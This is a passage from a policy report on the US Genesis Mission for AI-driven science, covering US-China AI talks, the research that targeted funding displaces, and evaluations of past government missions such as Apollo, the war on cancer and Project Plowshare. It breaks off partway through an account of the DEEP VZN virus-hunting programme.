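The Genesis Mission shares mainly with allies. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), officials are to seek international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* values the partnership with Japan at $1 billion. Such partnerships reduce the number of separate teams, which usually lowers the risk in the Armstrong model. But they do not reduce enmity between the United States and China, and could increase it if China sees them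 as an alliance against it.

### The talks between the United States and China

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, although President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. At a summit that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the next exchange was due by November.

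Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They did agree that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. But neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), and Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

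An incident channel could help if something goes wrong, for example by letting one country quickly tell the other that its AI-run laboratory had released a dangerous microbe by accident, not as an attack. However, the channel would not reveal what either country's laboratories are working on, and the announced agreements do not cover the choice of scientific targets. To slow a race, the two governments would need some way to check each other's work, as they eventually had for missiles. This would be harder for AI-driven science because satellite photographs can reveal missile silos but not what a model is learning.

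## What research does a chosen target displace?

A target displaces the research that would otherwise have used the same money, scientists, computers and laboratory time. The Genesis Mission has drawn heavily on existing research budgets, but it is much less clear which projects lost funding. Displacement can also make people less safe, because some of the research that governments pass over would have protected them.

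### How to measure the cost

Suppose an agency has $10 million and ten projects that cost $1 million each. The best project is worth 10 points, the next 9, and so on down to 1. The agency then sets aside $2 million for a national target.

If reviewers can rank the projects perfectly, the agency drops the worst two, which are worth 3 points together, so the target only has to be worth more than 3 points. If reviewers cannot tell the projects apart, the agency in effect drops two at random, which together are worth 11 points on average, so the same target displaces nearly four times as much value. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between.

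The right comparison is therefore with the projects that the target actually displaces, not with the average project or with doing nothing. The target's benefits should likewise be judged by what additional funding would add. If a fusion target already has $100 million, the next $10 million may add much less than a tenth of the total benefit.

A chosen target takes equipment and scientists, as well as money, from other research. British officials plan to let an AI for Science mission use about 80% of a public supercomputer for two weeks. The government has already paid for the machine, but everyone else will have to share the remaining fifth during that time. Projects also compete for time at X-ray sources and in robotic laboratories. Scientists who understand both AI and a field such as plasma physics are scarce, and training more takes years, so in the short run extra money mostly moves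 them from one project to another.

Applying for money takes time too. The first Genesis call drew over 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. If each application took 20 working days in total, the teams spent about 450 person-years on them, mostly on proposals that failed. Some of that work will be useful in later applications.

A target can also free up resources for other research. One Genesis challenge is to use AI to tune particle accelerators, which could leave more time for experiments of every kind. An estimate of how much research a target displaces should subtract gains like this.

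### Did Genesis take money from other science?

The Department of Energy's Office of Science is the largest American funder of the physical sciences, with a budget of about $8.2 billion a year. In November 2025, the department created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum technology. Cho, a reporter for *Science*, found that some observers feared the new offices would be carved out of the Office of Science, shrinking it, but one former manager suspected that the change was mostly for show.

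In March 2026, the department said it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics programmes. All the physicists interviewed for Cho's *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026) expected their programmes to be squeezed to help pay for Genesis. Some thought the merger had a more mundane cause, the department's loss of many staff.

Almeida (2026) reported on the blog of the company Granted AI that nuclear physicists' programme budgets would fall by about a third in fiscal year 2026, and that the department was redirecting the money to Genesis.

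In his November interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports of diverted research funds. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as diverting funds.

There is good evidence that Genesis uses money that could have paid for other research. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from IFP, traces most of the funding to the department's regular budget, including money that already supported work at the Office of Science, and to funds for research that the national laboratories direct themselves. *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson 2026), a presentation by the department's head of nuclear physics research, confirms that the $293 million call draws on "prior and current fiscal year funds". Some of this may be the extra money that Congress provided for AI in 2025, which was never available for ordinary physics, but the rest had other possible uses.

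Some Genesis projects probably displaced very little research. According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), the first $320 million of awards seems to have included AI projects that the department was already planning. The department had opened competitions for some of these projects in 2024, before the mission existed.

The claim about nuclear physics is harder to confirm. Stephenson puts research at $209.9 million in 2026, or 24% of the nuclear physics budget. Another 56% goes to running large facilities, and the remaining 20% to construction. *Support for research in nuclear physics*, a petition to Congress, warns that more than a third of university research groups in the field would lose their funding, but attributes this to the balance between research, facilities and construction. A large accelerator costs nearly as much to run when budgets are tight, so research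 grants are the easiest thing to cut, with or without Genesis.

Budget totals cannot show what research a target displaces, because the same dollar can count as both physics and Genesis. The particle physics programme is contributing to five of the February challenges, according to Rameika's *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (2026). If a team stops measuring rare nuclear decays and starts preparing old data for AI models, the nuclear physics budget stays the same.

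### The budget request for 2027

The president's budget request for 2027 would cut the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The table compares Zhang's figures for whole programmes with the Association of American Universities (AAU) figures for research alone.

| Programme | Change in whole programme | Change in research | Research budget, 2026 to 2027 |
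|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and chemistry | −20% | −38% | $930 million to $574 million |
| Particle physics | −9% | −34% | $431 million to $284 million |
| Computing | −1% | −31% | $160 million to $110 million |
| Nuclear physics | −9% | −30% | $210 million to $148 million |

The computing programme has the clearest trade-off. Its total budget would hardly change, but funding for research in applied mathematics would fall by 21% and in computer science by 40%. The department said that consolidating core research would allow more investment in supercomputers, quantum technology and AI.

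The $1.2 billion requested for the new AI and quantum office would come from money that Congress had set aside for hydrogen energy, so on paper it would displace hydrogen projects rather than physics.

Genesis also can't be blamed for all the proposed cuts. The president had asked for a 14% cut to the Office of Science a year earlier, before the mission began. The 2027 request would also cut the National Science Foundation from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, Liu reports. An administration that wanted to spend less on science might have proposed similar cuts without Genesis, and some physicists may have kept their funding because their work could be presented as part of it.

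Both chambers of Congress have so far rejected the new office's budget, and the House proposed cutting nuclear physics research by about $10 million instead of the requested $62 million. The Senate's draft ceiling on Genesis spending, reported by Wilkinson, would also limit how much other research the mission could displace.

Some of the proposed cuts would hurt the mission itself. For the Genesis challenge on water, officials want to train AI models on the department's observations of the atmosphere and land. But the budget request would close the facility that collects many of the atmospheric measurements and end most of the department's management of environmental data. Officials could still train the models on old records, but they would have fewer new observations to check the forecasts against.

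Decisions about equipment may prolong displacement for years. The department has asked its science advisory committee to rank the facilities it will need until 2036 and to consider how they would support Genesis. Some scientists doubt that the committee, which is smaller than the arrangement it replaced, can plan the future of the physical sciences (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*). A committee without a nuclear physicist, for example, might not know what the field would lose if an accelerator closed.

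### How much does it cost to move a scientist?

Money alone does not determine which topics scientists pursue. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, uses data from the National Institutes of Health, which mostly funds ideas that scientists propose themselves but also invites applications on particular topics. Myers measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work, then examined how that similarity and the amount of money on offer affected who applied.

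He found that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to change topic even slightly. Somebody who has spent ten years studying yeast has the equipment, staff and reputation for that work, and would have to rebuild much of this to study a virus.

A small grant is likely to attract people who already work close to the target. The smaller Genesis awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 and last nine months, which is probably enough for a materials laboratory to try an AI tool but not to switch to biology. Small awards therefore redirect and displace little research.

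Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the cost of attracting them. But this also means that other subjects may lose some of their best people.

### What happens when the money leaves?

For 25 years after the Second World War, the American military paid for more university research in engineering and the physical sciences than any other funder in the world. Political support for this funding collapsed during the Vietnam War, and Congress restricted what the military could fund. By the mid-1970s, the military's university research contracts had fallen by nearly 70% in real terms from their late-1960s peak, and they never fully recovered.

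Daniel Gross, Bhaven Sampat and Hansen Zhang study the consequences of cuts to military research funding in *Retreating from Science*, which Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* quotes at length. They combined about a dozen sources on grants, university finances, scientists, publications and patents, mostly from 1960 to 1990. They used a national register to identify which scientists had military funding in 1970, just before the largest cuts, so they could compare universities, fields and people that depended heavily on the military with others that did not.

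The more dependent universities and fields later published less and trained fewer PhD students. Early-career scientists with military funding became more likely to leave academia. In the affected fields, American research output fell relative to other countries, and so did innovation in the technologies that relied most on this research.

The comparison is more informative than a before-and-after study, because all American universities went through the same recession and the same war. It could still mislead if the military happened to favour fields that were about to decline anyway. The study measures only the loss to science and omits what the government gained by spending the money elsewhere.

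The cuts of the 1970s were much deeper than anything that has happened at the Office of Science, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effects there, but a better guide to how long the effects can last. A student who leaves physics for banking is unlikely to come back when the budget recovers, and budget figures don't count the students they would have taught. Together with Myers's results, this suggests that a government can drive researchers out of a field much more easily than it can draw them into a new one.

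### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

A target may displace research even if no budget is cut, because scientists who adopt AI tend to choose different problems. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, using 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and checked its answers against human experts' judgments.

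Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But AI-assisted papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics and led to 22% less engagement between scientists.

The researchers measured the range by using another model to place each paper on a kind of map, with similar papers close together. They compared how widely AI papers and other papers were spread. The 4.6% is the difference in this spread and doesn't measure how many topics have disappeared.

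The differences between individual scientists may also partly reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists at rich universities may adopt it sooner and would have published more anyway. I would put more weight on the narrowing of research, which fits a simple explanation. AI works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists who use it gather around the same datasets.

Governments could counteract this by paying for data on neglected problems. But Gil's preference for problems with "good data scaling laws" favours subjects that AI already suits. IFP warns that some fields still lack the data or instruments that AI needs, and wants the department to keep supporting them. It also notes that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, was trained on a collection of structures begun at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The collection dates from the 1970s, when nobody could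 have justified it by its value to AI.

### How many Genesis targets are protective?

By a fairly strict count, 5 of the 33 challenges on the Department of Energy's July list are protective. The count includes a challenge only if its main product would help prevent, detect or respond to an attack, an accident or an outbreak. It excludes treatments for ordinary diseases, as well as weapons meant to deter an enemy. The five are:

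- detecting biological threats and tracing their origin
- responding to nuclear emergencies
- tracing nuclear material, or the debris of an explosion, to its source
- finding secret nuclear weapons programmes
- checking that important software does what it should.

The third is debatable, because officials want to trace an attack mainly so that the United States can threaten to retaliate. Nuclear clean-up could be a sixth, since it removes a hazard, but officials mostly emphasise its cost and the reuse of land and materials. Three other challenges are about designing or producing weapons.

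A count like this gives every challenge the same weight, whatever its budget, so it is a poor measure of how much money goes to protection but more useful for finding gaps. Three of the five protective challenges are nuclear and only one is biological, although the list also includes broad challenges on drug discovery, industrial biology and predicting living systems. None of the 33 is about making AI safe. The software challenge comes closest, but it is about verifying programs such as those that run power stations, not whether an AI agent will follow its instructions.

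AI safety is not on the list, but other agencies and companies do fund it. The choice of targets therefore displaces the extra safety research that the mission's computers, data and staff could have made possible. For example, the same laboratories could test whether biological models give dangerous help, or whether an AI agent running a robotic laboratory can be tricked into making a toxin.

Protective research is also at a disadvantage when officials favour problems with plenty of data. Drug companies have tested millions of molecules, but there have been few engineered outbreaks and no nuclear terrorist attacks to learn from. Records of even common events, such as minor laboratory accidents, are patchy because people have reasons not to report their mistakes. Somebody would have to pay for better reporting before an AI model could learn much from these records, and a proposal to collect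 accident reports would do badly in a competition that rewards existing data.

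## What do evaluations of past missions show about targets chosen from the top?

Past missions tended to succeed when officials could say exactly what counted as success and scientists already understood most of the problem. The evidence for this is weaker than the missions' fame suggests. Few evaluators could compare a mission with what would have happened without it, almost none measured safety, and people with a stake in a mission often helped to judge it.

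### Apollo

In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space project that the United States could win. A month later, he set the target of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. NASA met the target in July 1969, and television viewers could see that it had.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget grew from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of federal spending. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion in total, not adjusted for inflation.

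Supporters of missions often credit Apollo with wider economic benefits, and Kantor and Whalley tried to measure them. This is difficult because NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at technology and might have grown anyway. They therefore used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies a country needed to reach space. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already worked on those technologies, then compared the growth of those industries up to 1992 with that of others.

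Kantor explains in *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) that the space industries grew by 35% to 50% relative to other industries. Other industries in the same county did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The space firms hired more people and produced more, but they did not become much more productive.

Kantor and Whalley (2025) also estimated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar of government spending. Their estimate was 1.6 in a 2023 draft but about 0.3 in the published version, which means that each dollar spent on NASA's contractors produced about 30 cents of extra output. The usual range for government spending is 0.6 to 0.8, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

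The estimate fell by four-fifths between drafts, so it deserves some caution. But neither version found that new technology spread to nearby firms. The economists looked only at manufacturing and left out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, so they may have missed some benefits. Whalley thinks people should judge a mission mainly by how much they value its goal, which in this case was getting to the Moon.

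### The wartime research office

President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development in 1941 to solve military problems. It spent $536 million, or nearly $8 billion in 2020 money (Gross and Sampat, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, 2020).

The office chose its targets less centrally than NASA did. Ideas for weapons and equipment came from its own scientists, the armed forces or allied governments. Specialists turned each idea into a plan, a committee voted on it, and the office's director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, made the final decision. Bush later recalled that most of the worthwhile programmes began when civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field.

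The office often paid for rival solutions. For penicillin, it backed chemists who wanted to make the drug artificially and helped companies that were growing it from mould. Some chemists promised results within months, but they failed. The mould growers increased monthly output from 425 million units in June 1943 to nearly 650 billion two years later.

The search for a malaria drug was less straightforward. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and found chloroquine, which came too late to help the troops but became a major treatment after the war. The army relied instead on atabrine, an older German drug, after tests showed it was safe and effective.

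To study the office's lasting effects, Gross and Sampat compared patents in the technologies and counties that received a lot of its money with patents elsewhere. By 1970, Americans were patenting over 50% more in the favoured technologies than the British and French, according to the NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). In communications and electronics, places with twice as many of the office's patents had 60% to 65% more manufacturing jobs in the 1970s.

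These gains were largest in counties that were already strong in the same technologies, so the office may have chosen places that would have grown anyway. Gross responds in the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024) that before the war these counties had more patents but were not pulling further ahead. Sampat adds that this kind of spending can widen the gap between regions.

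The comparison does not show how much the office helped win the war. Gross and Sampat admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it, and that much of the evidence comes from people who worked there.

Apollo and the wartime office both concentrated on practical problems, but only the wartime office seems to have had large effects on the rest of the economy. A likely reason is that microwave radar was a new technology with many civilian uses, while Apollo, in Kantor's view, mostly combined existing ideas. If so, the missions with the greatest economic benefits may also have high dual-use exposure, because a technology that thousands of companies can adapt is often easier for an attacker to adapt too.

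### The war on cancer

In 1971, President Nixon called for a campaign against cancer like the effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon". The philanthropist Mary Lasker had rallied support in Congress, according to *Mission Possible?*, an account of the campaign by the New York cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering. Benno Schmidt, an investment banker on the centre's board, led the panel that the Senate appointed to plan the campaign.

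Craig Thompson, who ran the centre when it published this account, thinks the comparison with Apollo was misleading. NASA already had the physics it needed, but nobody understood cancer well enough to engineer a cure. Schmidt knew that basic research had to come first, but the public heard a promise of victory. Many leading scientists opposed the plan because they feared it would take money from other research.

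The National Cancer Institute's annual budget grew from $227 million to about $6 billion over 50 years, according to the American Cancer Society, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that the age-adjusted cancer death rate among men rose from 249 per 100,000 in 1970 to 280 in 1990, then fell to 221 by 2006. By 2019, the rate for both sexes was 27% lower than in 1971. The review *The role of aging in cancer* describes this as less than an unqualified success.

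Death rates are a poor measure of the mission because they also depend on how many people smoke and how early doctors find tumours. They miss some of its scientific results. Within ten years, for example, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop discovered that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer.

A smaller programme within the institute had a more specific target. Since 1964, officials had been looking for viruses that cause human cancer, in the hope of making vaccines. A committee under the biologist Norton Zinder reviewed the programme in 1974, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* describes what it found:

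- The programme had handed out $42 million through 131 contracts in a single year, but supported only a small fraction of the relevant scientists.
- The people who reviewed contracts usually held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 they often sat on the committee that reviewed their own.
- Renewal was almost automatic, which partly explained why some of the research was poor.
- The targets had become "fuzzy" while the money kept growing, so the programme seemed to have become "an end in itself".

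The committee still wanted the research to continue. The programme's managers stressed this in their reply, which the Cancer History Project (1974) reproduces, and argued that the basic issue was whether to use contracts or grants.

Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* defends the programme more strongly. He argues that its methods later helped scientists identify the virus that causes AIDS, and he quotes James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who called the programme's reputation as a failure "unfair". Baker directed the institute from 1970 to 1972, so he was partly defending his own work. But viruses do cause some human cancers, including most cervical cancer, and a vaccine against cervical cancer arrived in 2006.

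Zinder's review was much tougher than the mission's official yearly evaluation, which the law assigned to the President's Cancer Panel. Schmidt chaired the panel, and two of its other early members ran large cancer centres.

### The Human Genome Project

The goal of the Human Genome Project was to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Officials at the US Department of Energy pushed the idea in 1986, and many biologists objected that it would take money from smaller projects. In 1988, a committee of scientists recommended a more gradual plan, in which researchers would first map the genome, study simpler organisms and develop faster machines. The department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the project in 1990 with partners in other countries. They finished in 2003, two years early, although some difficult stretches of DNA remained unread until 2022.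 The American share cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

Battelle, a research contractor, published the best-known economic evaluation of the Human Genome Project in 2011. It estimated that every federal dollar spent on the project had produced $141 of economic activity. But it counted almost the whole genomics industry as a result of the project, which assumes that little of the industry would have existed otherwise. A foundation linked to a maker of sequencing machines paid for the study.

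The economist Heidi Williams made a more careful comparison in 2013. The public project put its data online within a day, while Celera, a rival company, temporarily restricted the use of genes it sequenced first. Williams found 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development on Celera's genes. This is good evidence for sharing data, and it also shows what a government would give up by restricting data for safety reasons.

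The project also set money aside to study its own ethical, legal and social implications. NIH first spent about 3% of its genome budget on this and later 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy spent about 3%. Researchers used the money to study questions such as who should see the results of a genetic test and whether an insurer could refuse somebody with a gene that raises the risk of disease.

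Their work helped make the case for a 2008 law that bans genetic discrimination by American health insurers and employers. Their share of the credit is unclear, because patient groups and scientists also lobbied for the law for over a decade. A congressional committee had complained in 1992 that the programme had no good way to turn its findings into policy. The money created a field of experts but gave them no power to delay or change the sequencing.

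### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project in 2013 through a competition for very large research projects. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes the project's goal as understanding the human brain by modelling it in a computer. According to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*, it started with a budget of €1 billion and spent about €600 million.

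Within a year, neuroscientists were arguing about the project in public. Some thought a detailed simulation was premature, and many were angry that its leaders had pushed out research on thinking and behaviour. In July 2014, several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the Commission asking for a review of the project's science and management.

The project appointed a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. In March 2015, the committee recommended that the project set a few concrete, achievable goals, run fewer activities, bring back research on thinking, and fund outside scientists. The project accepted all of these recommendations and changed its leadership. From then on, it concentrated more on building EBRAINS, a shared platform of brain maps, data and simulation tools.

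*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) judges the project very favourably. It reports more than 3,000 publications, a detailed atlas of the brain, and a model of individual patients' epilepsy that doctors are testing as a guide to surgery. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. The assessment also accepts that scientists still do not fully understand the brain.

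The assessment has several weaknesses. All five panel members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and they relied largely on its own reports and on interviews with its leaders. The panel describes the project's specific objective as building a research platform, which it did, but the original proposal also hoped "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", which remained unachieved. The panel admits that its figures for EBRAINS may be biased because they do not separate regular users from people who logged in once.

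Changing the goal was probably the right decision, but the dispute would have cost less if, before committing the money, the Commission had asked more neuroscientists whether the first goal was realistic.

### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, aiming for 300 million doses of a safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Health and defence officials ran the programme and spent well over $10 billion.

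The government backed six vaccines using three different technologies, in case one technology did not work. It also paid companies to make doses before the trials had finished. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose its money and throw the doses away.

This saved months without shortening the main safety tests. The large trials each had about 30,000 volunteers or more, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies to follow at least half of them for two months after their last dose. White House officials resisted this rule, but the FDA kept it. The agency authorised two vaccines in December 2020, and Americans had received more than 300 million doses by summer 2021.

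The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, evaluated the programme by comparing its progress with its plans. That comparison cannot show how much sooner the vaccines arrived because of the programme. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no money from the American government to develop it, although the government had promised to buy 100 million doses for nearly $2 billion. Scientists had also already studied related viruses and this type of vaccine for years.

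In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Warp Speed gained much of its speed by risking money instead, which a government can do more easily than a company.

### The European Union's missions

The EU's five missions are to adapt to climate change, fight cancer, restore oceans and rivers, make 100 cities climate-neutral, and improve soil. EU legislation set the broad areas, boards of experts proposed goals for 2030, and the Commission adopted the missions in 2021. The cancer mission spent €480 million on 61 research projects between 2021 and 2024.

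Some of the goals are easier to check than others. A city can measure its emissions, but the cancer mission aims to improve the lives of more than three million people, and officials could claim to have done that on many different grounds. The soil mission could meet one of its main targets, setting up 100 test sites, without improving much soil.

The Commission adopted its first assessment of the EU missions in July 2023, Agence Europe reports. It reviewed how officials had chosen the missions, along with their management, budgets, focus and progress. The Commission concluded that the missions were on track for 2030, according to UKRO's *Results of the First Review of EU Missions Published*. This is weak evidence, because the Commission was assessing its own programme after two years and could mostly judge plans and spending.

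### Which features go with success?

This table compares the missions on two features that officials could have considered in advance. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Mission | Clear end point? | Main science known? | Original goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wartime research office | Yes, for most projects | Mostly | In many projects |
| War on cancer | No | No | No, but death rates later fell |
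| Human Genome Project | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Human Brain Project | No | No | No, but it built a useful platform |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| EU missions | In some cases | Varies | Too early to say |

The pattern fits Leya Mohsin's argument, in an article that the Good Science Project summarises, that successful moonshots had a very clear goal and a clear idea of how to reach it. Gil's search for problems with good data scaling laws is one way to look for goals with a known route, but a model can improve steadily on a test without getting much closer to a working drug or reactor.

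When the science needed to reach a target is already known, somebody might have solved the problem soon even without a government mission. The war on cancer missed its goal but helped pay for discoveries that few people expected, so a government that funded only problems with a clear route to a solution would miss some of the most important research.

### The missing failures

Researchers study famous successes more than failures, which can make ordinary features look like causes of success. Suppose governments start 20 missions and five succeed. Four of the five had a strict deadline, so a historian who studies only the successes might recommend deadlines. But if 12 of the 15 failures also had one, then 80% of each group had a deadline, and it made no visible difference.

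Politicians make the same mistake when they borrow the name of a famous past project. Gross and Sampat point out that people have called for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, AIDS, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting Manhattan from rising seas.

In their 1991 book *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six large American programmes to develop commercial technology, including a supersonic airliner, a new type of nuclear reactor and synthetic fuels. They judged only one, on communications satellites, a clear success and four almost complete failures. Politicians often kept a failing programme going because it provided jobs in their districts. Cohen and Noll picked programmes that were meant to be commercial, so their results may be too pessimistic for a mission like Apollo, which did not have to produce a commercial product.

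### Mazzucato and her critics

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known supporter of missions. In her 2021 book *Mission Economy*, she argues that governments should set bold goals, share the risks and rewards with companies, and let many groups try different solutions, rather than only correct market failures. Her main example is Apollo, which she credits with advances in software and many everyday products.

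Her 2018 report for the Commission helped inspire the EU's missions. It proposed five criteria for choosing them, including wide relevance to society and a measurable goal with a deadline, but none concerned possible harm.

Kantor and Whalley's results cast doubt on the economic part of Mazzucato's case. Kantor and Whalley also cite much older doubts. The economist Robert Fogel questioned the commercial value of space research in 1966, and a survey of space scientists soon after Apollo suggested that NASA's contribution to technology was mostly incremental. Mazzucato could fairly reply that the Kantor and Whalley study did not cover universities or most of the service economy, where software had much of its effect.

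Other critics doubt that governments can choose well. In *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection edited by Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula, several economists argue that officials lack the necessary information, that companies lobby for missions that suit them, and that supporters ignore what else the money could have funded. The virus programme's contractors, who reviewed one another's contracts, illustrate the second problem. But peer review and markets have their own biases, so these arguments do not show that missions are worse than the alternatives.

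In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Richard Nelson asked why a country that put people on the Moon could not fix its poorest neighbourhoods. Part of his answer was that the Moon landing needed little agreement from the public and used knowledge that engineers already had or could develop. With poor schools, people disagree about the goal, nobody is sure which teaching methods work, and thousands of teachers and parents have to change what they do.

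Mazzucato accepts that social problems are harder than a Moon landing and wants citizens to help design missions. Gross and Sampat studied the wartime evidence and reached a conclusion similar to Nelson's. They think the office's methods suit problems where the government buys and uses the result, as an army does, but may not be enough for climate change, where users are scattered and have different needs. A drug that AI designs in 100 days will help few people if hospitals cannot afford it.

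### How many evaluations measured safety?

Only the evaluation of Warp Speed treated safety as a main result, because a safe vaccine was the goal. Economic studies of Apollo and the wartime office measured output, jobs and patents. The Human Brain Project's panel counted publications, patents, companies and users, and the EU's first review had no separate heading for safety.

Yet the work was dangerous. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three Apollo astronauts, and NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968. NASA also feared that lunar microbes might infect people on Earth, so it quarantined the first crews to return from the Moon. But the first crew opened their capsule in the Pacific Ocean before entering quarantine, so any microbes could already have escaped.

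The wartime office's malaria researchers tested drugs on prisoners. Gross and Sampat mention these tests and suggest that the rush for results led to practices questionable even at the time, but they do not try to count the people harmed. Cancer researchers knew the viruses they studied might infect them. According to *Virus Studies*, an account from the period, the National Cancer Institute trained staff and built a mobile laboratory to contain the viruses. The main findings of the Zinder review were about money, management and the quality of the research.

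As a result, the evaluations do not show whether missions cause more accidents than ordinary research, or whether safety rules usually slow them down. Misuse is particularly hard to measure, because an attack may happen decades after the research and investigators may never trace it to that work. But evaluators could at least record laboratory accidents, results that scientists decided not to publish, and projects that reviewers changed or stopped.

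## When have governments changed or dropped a scientific target because it was dangerous?

Governments have sometimes stopped dangerous research, but rarely because of the danger alone. Stopping was least disruptive when somebody objected before the work began. It did the most damage to useful research when officials halted a broad category of experiments instead of a particular project.

### Project Plowshare

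The US Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare in 1957 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Its best-known supporter was the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. Proposals included reversing rivers, melting ice packs, and setting off small earthquakes to prevent large ones, according to the history magazine Distillations.

Project Chariot, a 1958 plan to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson in north-west Alaska, was the first project that officials seriously considered. According to Ground Truth Alaska's *Project Chariot*, the explosives would have had the power of 160 Hiroshima bombs and been detonated about 30 miles from the Inupiat village of Point Hope. The harbour made little commercial sense, because sea ice would have closed it for most of the year. But in Popular Science's *When the U.S. almost nuked Alaska*, the historian Scott Kaufman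 explains that Chariot was also meant to supply data for Plowshare's most ambitious idea, a new canal across Central America.

The commission paid scientists to study the site, and some of them became critics of the commission. Biologists from the University of Alaska pointed out that lichens absorb radioactive fallout from the air and are eaten by caribou, which the people of Point Hope ate. Fallout from earlier weapons tests had already entered the Arctic food chain this way. The villagers also objected, and environmental groups later joined them.

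The commission shelved Chariot in 1962. About a month earlier, it had blown a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert, which gave it much of the data it had wanted from Alaska. The opposition may therefore have succeeded partly because the commission no longer needed the project. Two of the biologists, Leslie Viereck and William Pruitt, lost their university jobs after criticising the project.

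Even the preparations left some contamination. Scientists brought irradiated soil from Nevada to see how it would affect the local environment, and the soil stayed at the site for more than 30 years, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Project Chariot Site, Alaska*.

Plowshare continued for 15 years after Chariot ended. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, which made it much harder to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives. The commission then tried to release natural gas trapped in dense rock by cracking the rock with underground nuclear explosions, in New Mexico in 1967 and in Colorado in 1969 and 1973.

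The explosions did release gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody ever sold it to the public. By 1974, the tests had cost about $82 million, and by one estimate 25 years of gas sales would have recovered no more than 40% of that. Colorado's voters then changed the state constitution to require a statewide vote before any further nuclear explosion. The programme ended in 1977.

The evidence against the gas tests was much better than the evidence against Chariot because engineers could measure the radioactivity in the gas. But they could do so only after the explosions, which left radioactive material underground that the government still monitors. The government lost little by stopping the tests, because companies later learned to extract gas from similar rock by fracturing it with high-pressure fluid.

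### DEEP VZN

In October 2021, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a programme to find unknown animal viruses that might infect people, with a planned budget of $125 million over five years. Washington State University would have led the work, starting in 12 countries. Researchers would have looked for new members of the three families that include the viruses that cause COVID-19, Ebola and Nipah, according to DT Next's *US shuts controversial $125 mn wildlife virus hunting programme over safety*.

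The programme was meant to reduce the danger from pandemics. Supporters argued that if a country knew which viruses its bats carried, it could watch for the first human infections, and scientists could start on tests and vaccines sooner. The programme would also have trained local staff to collect and study viruses safely.

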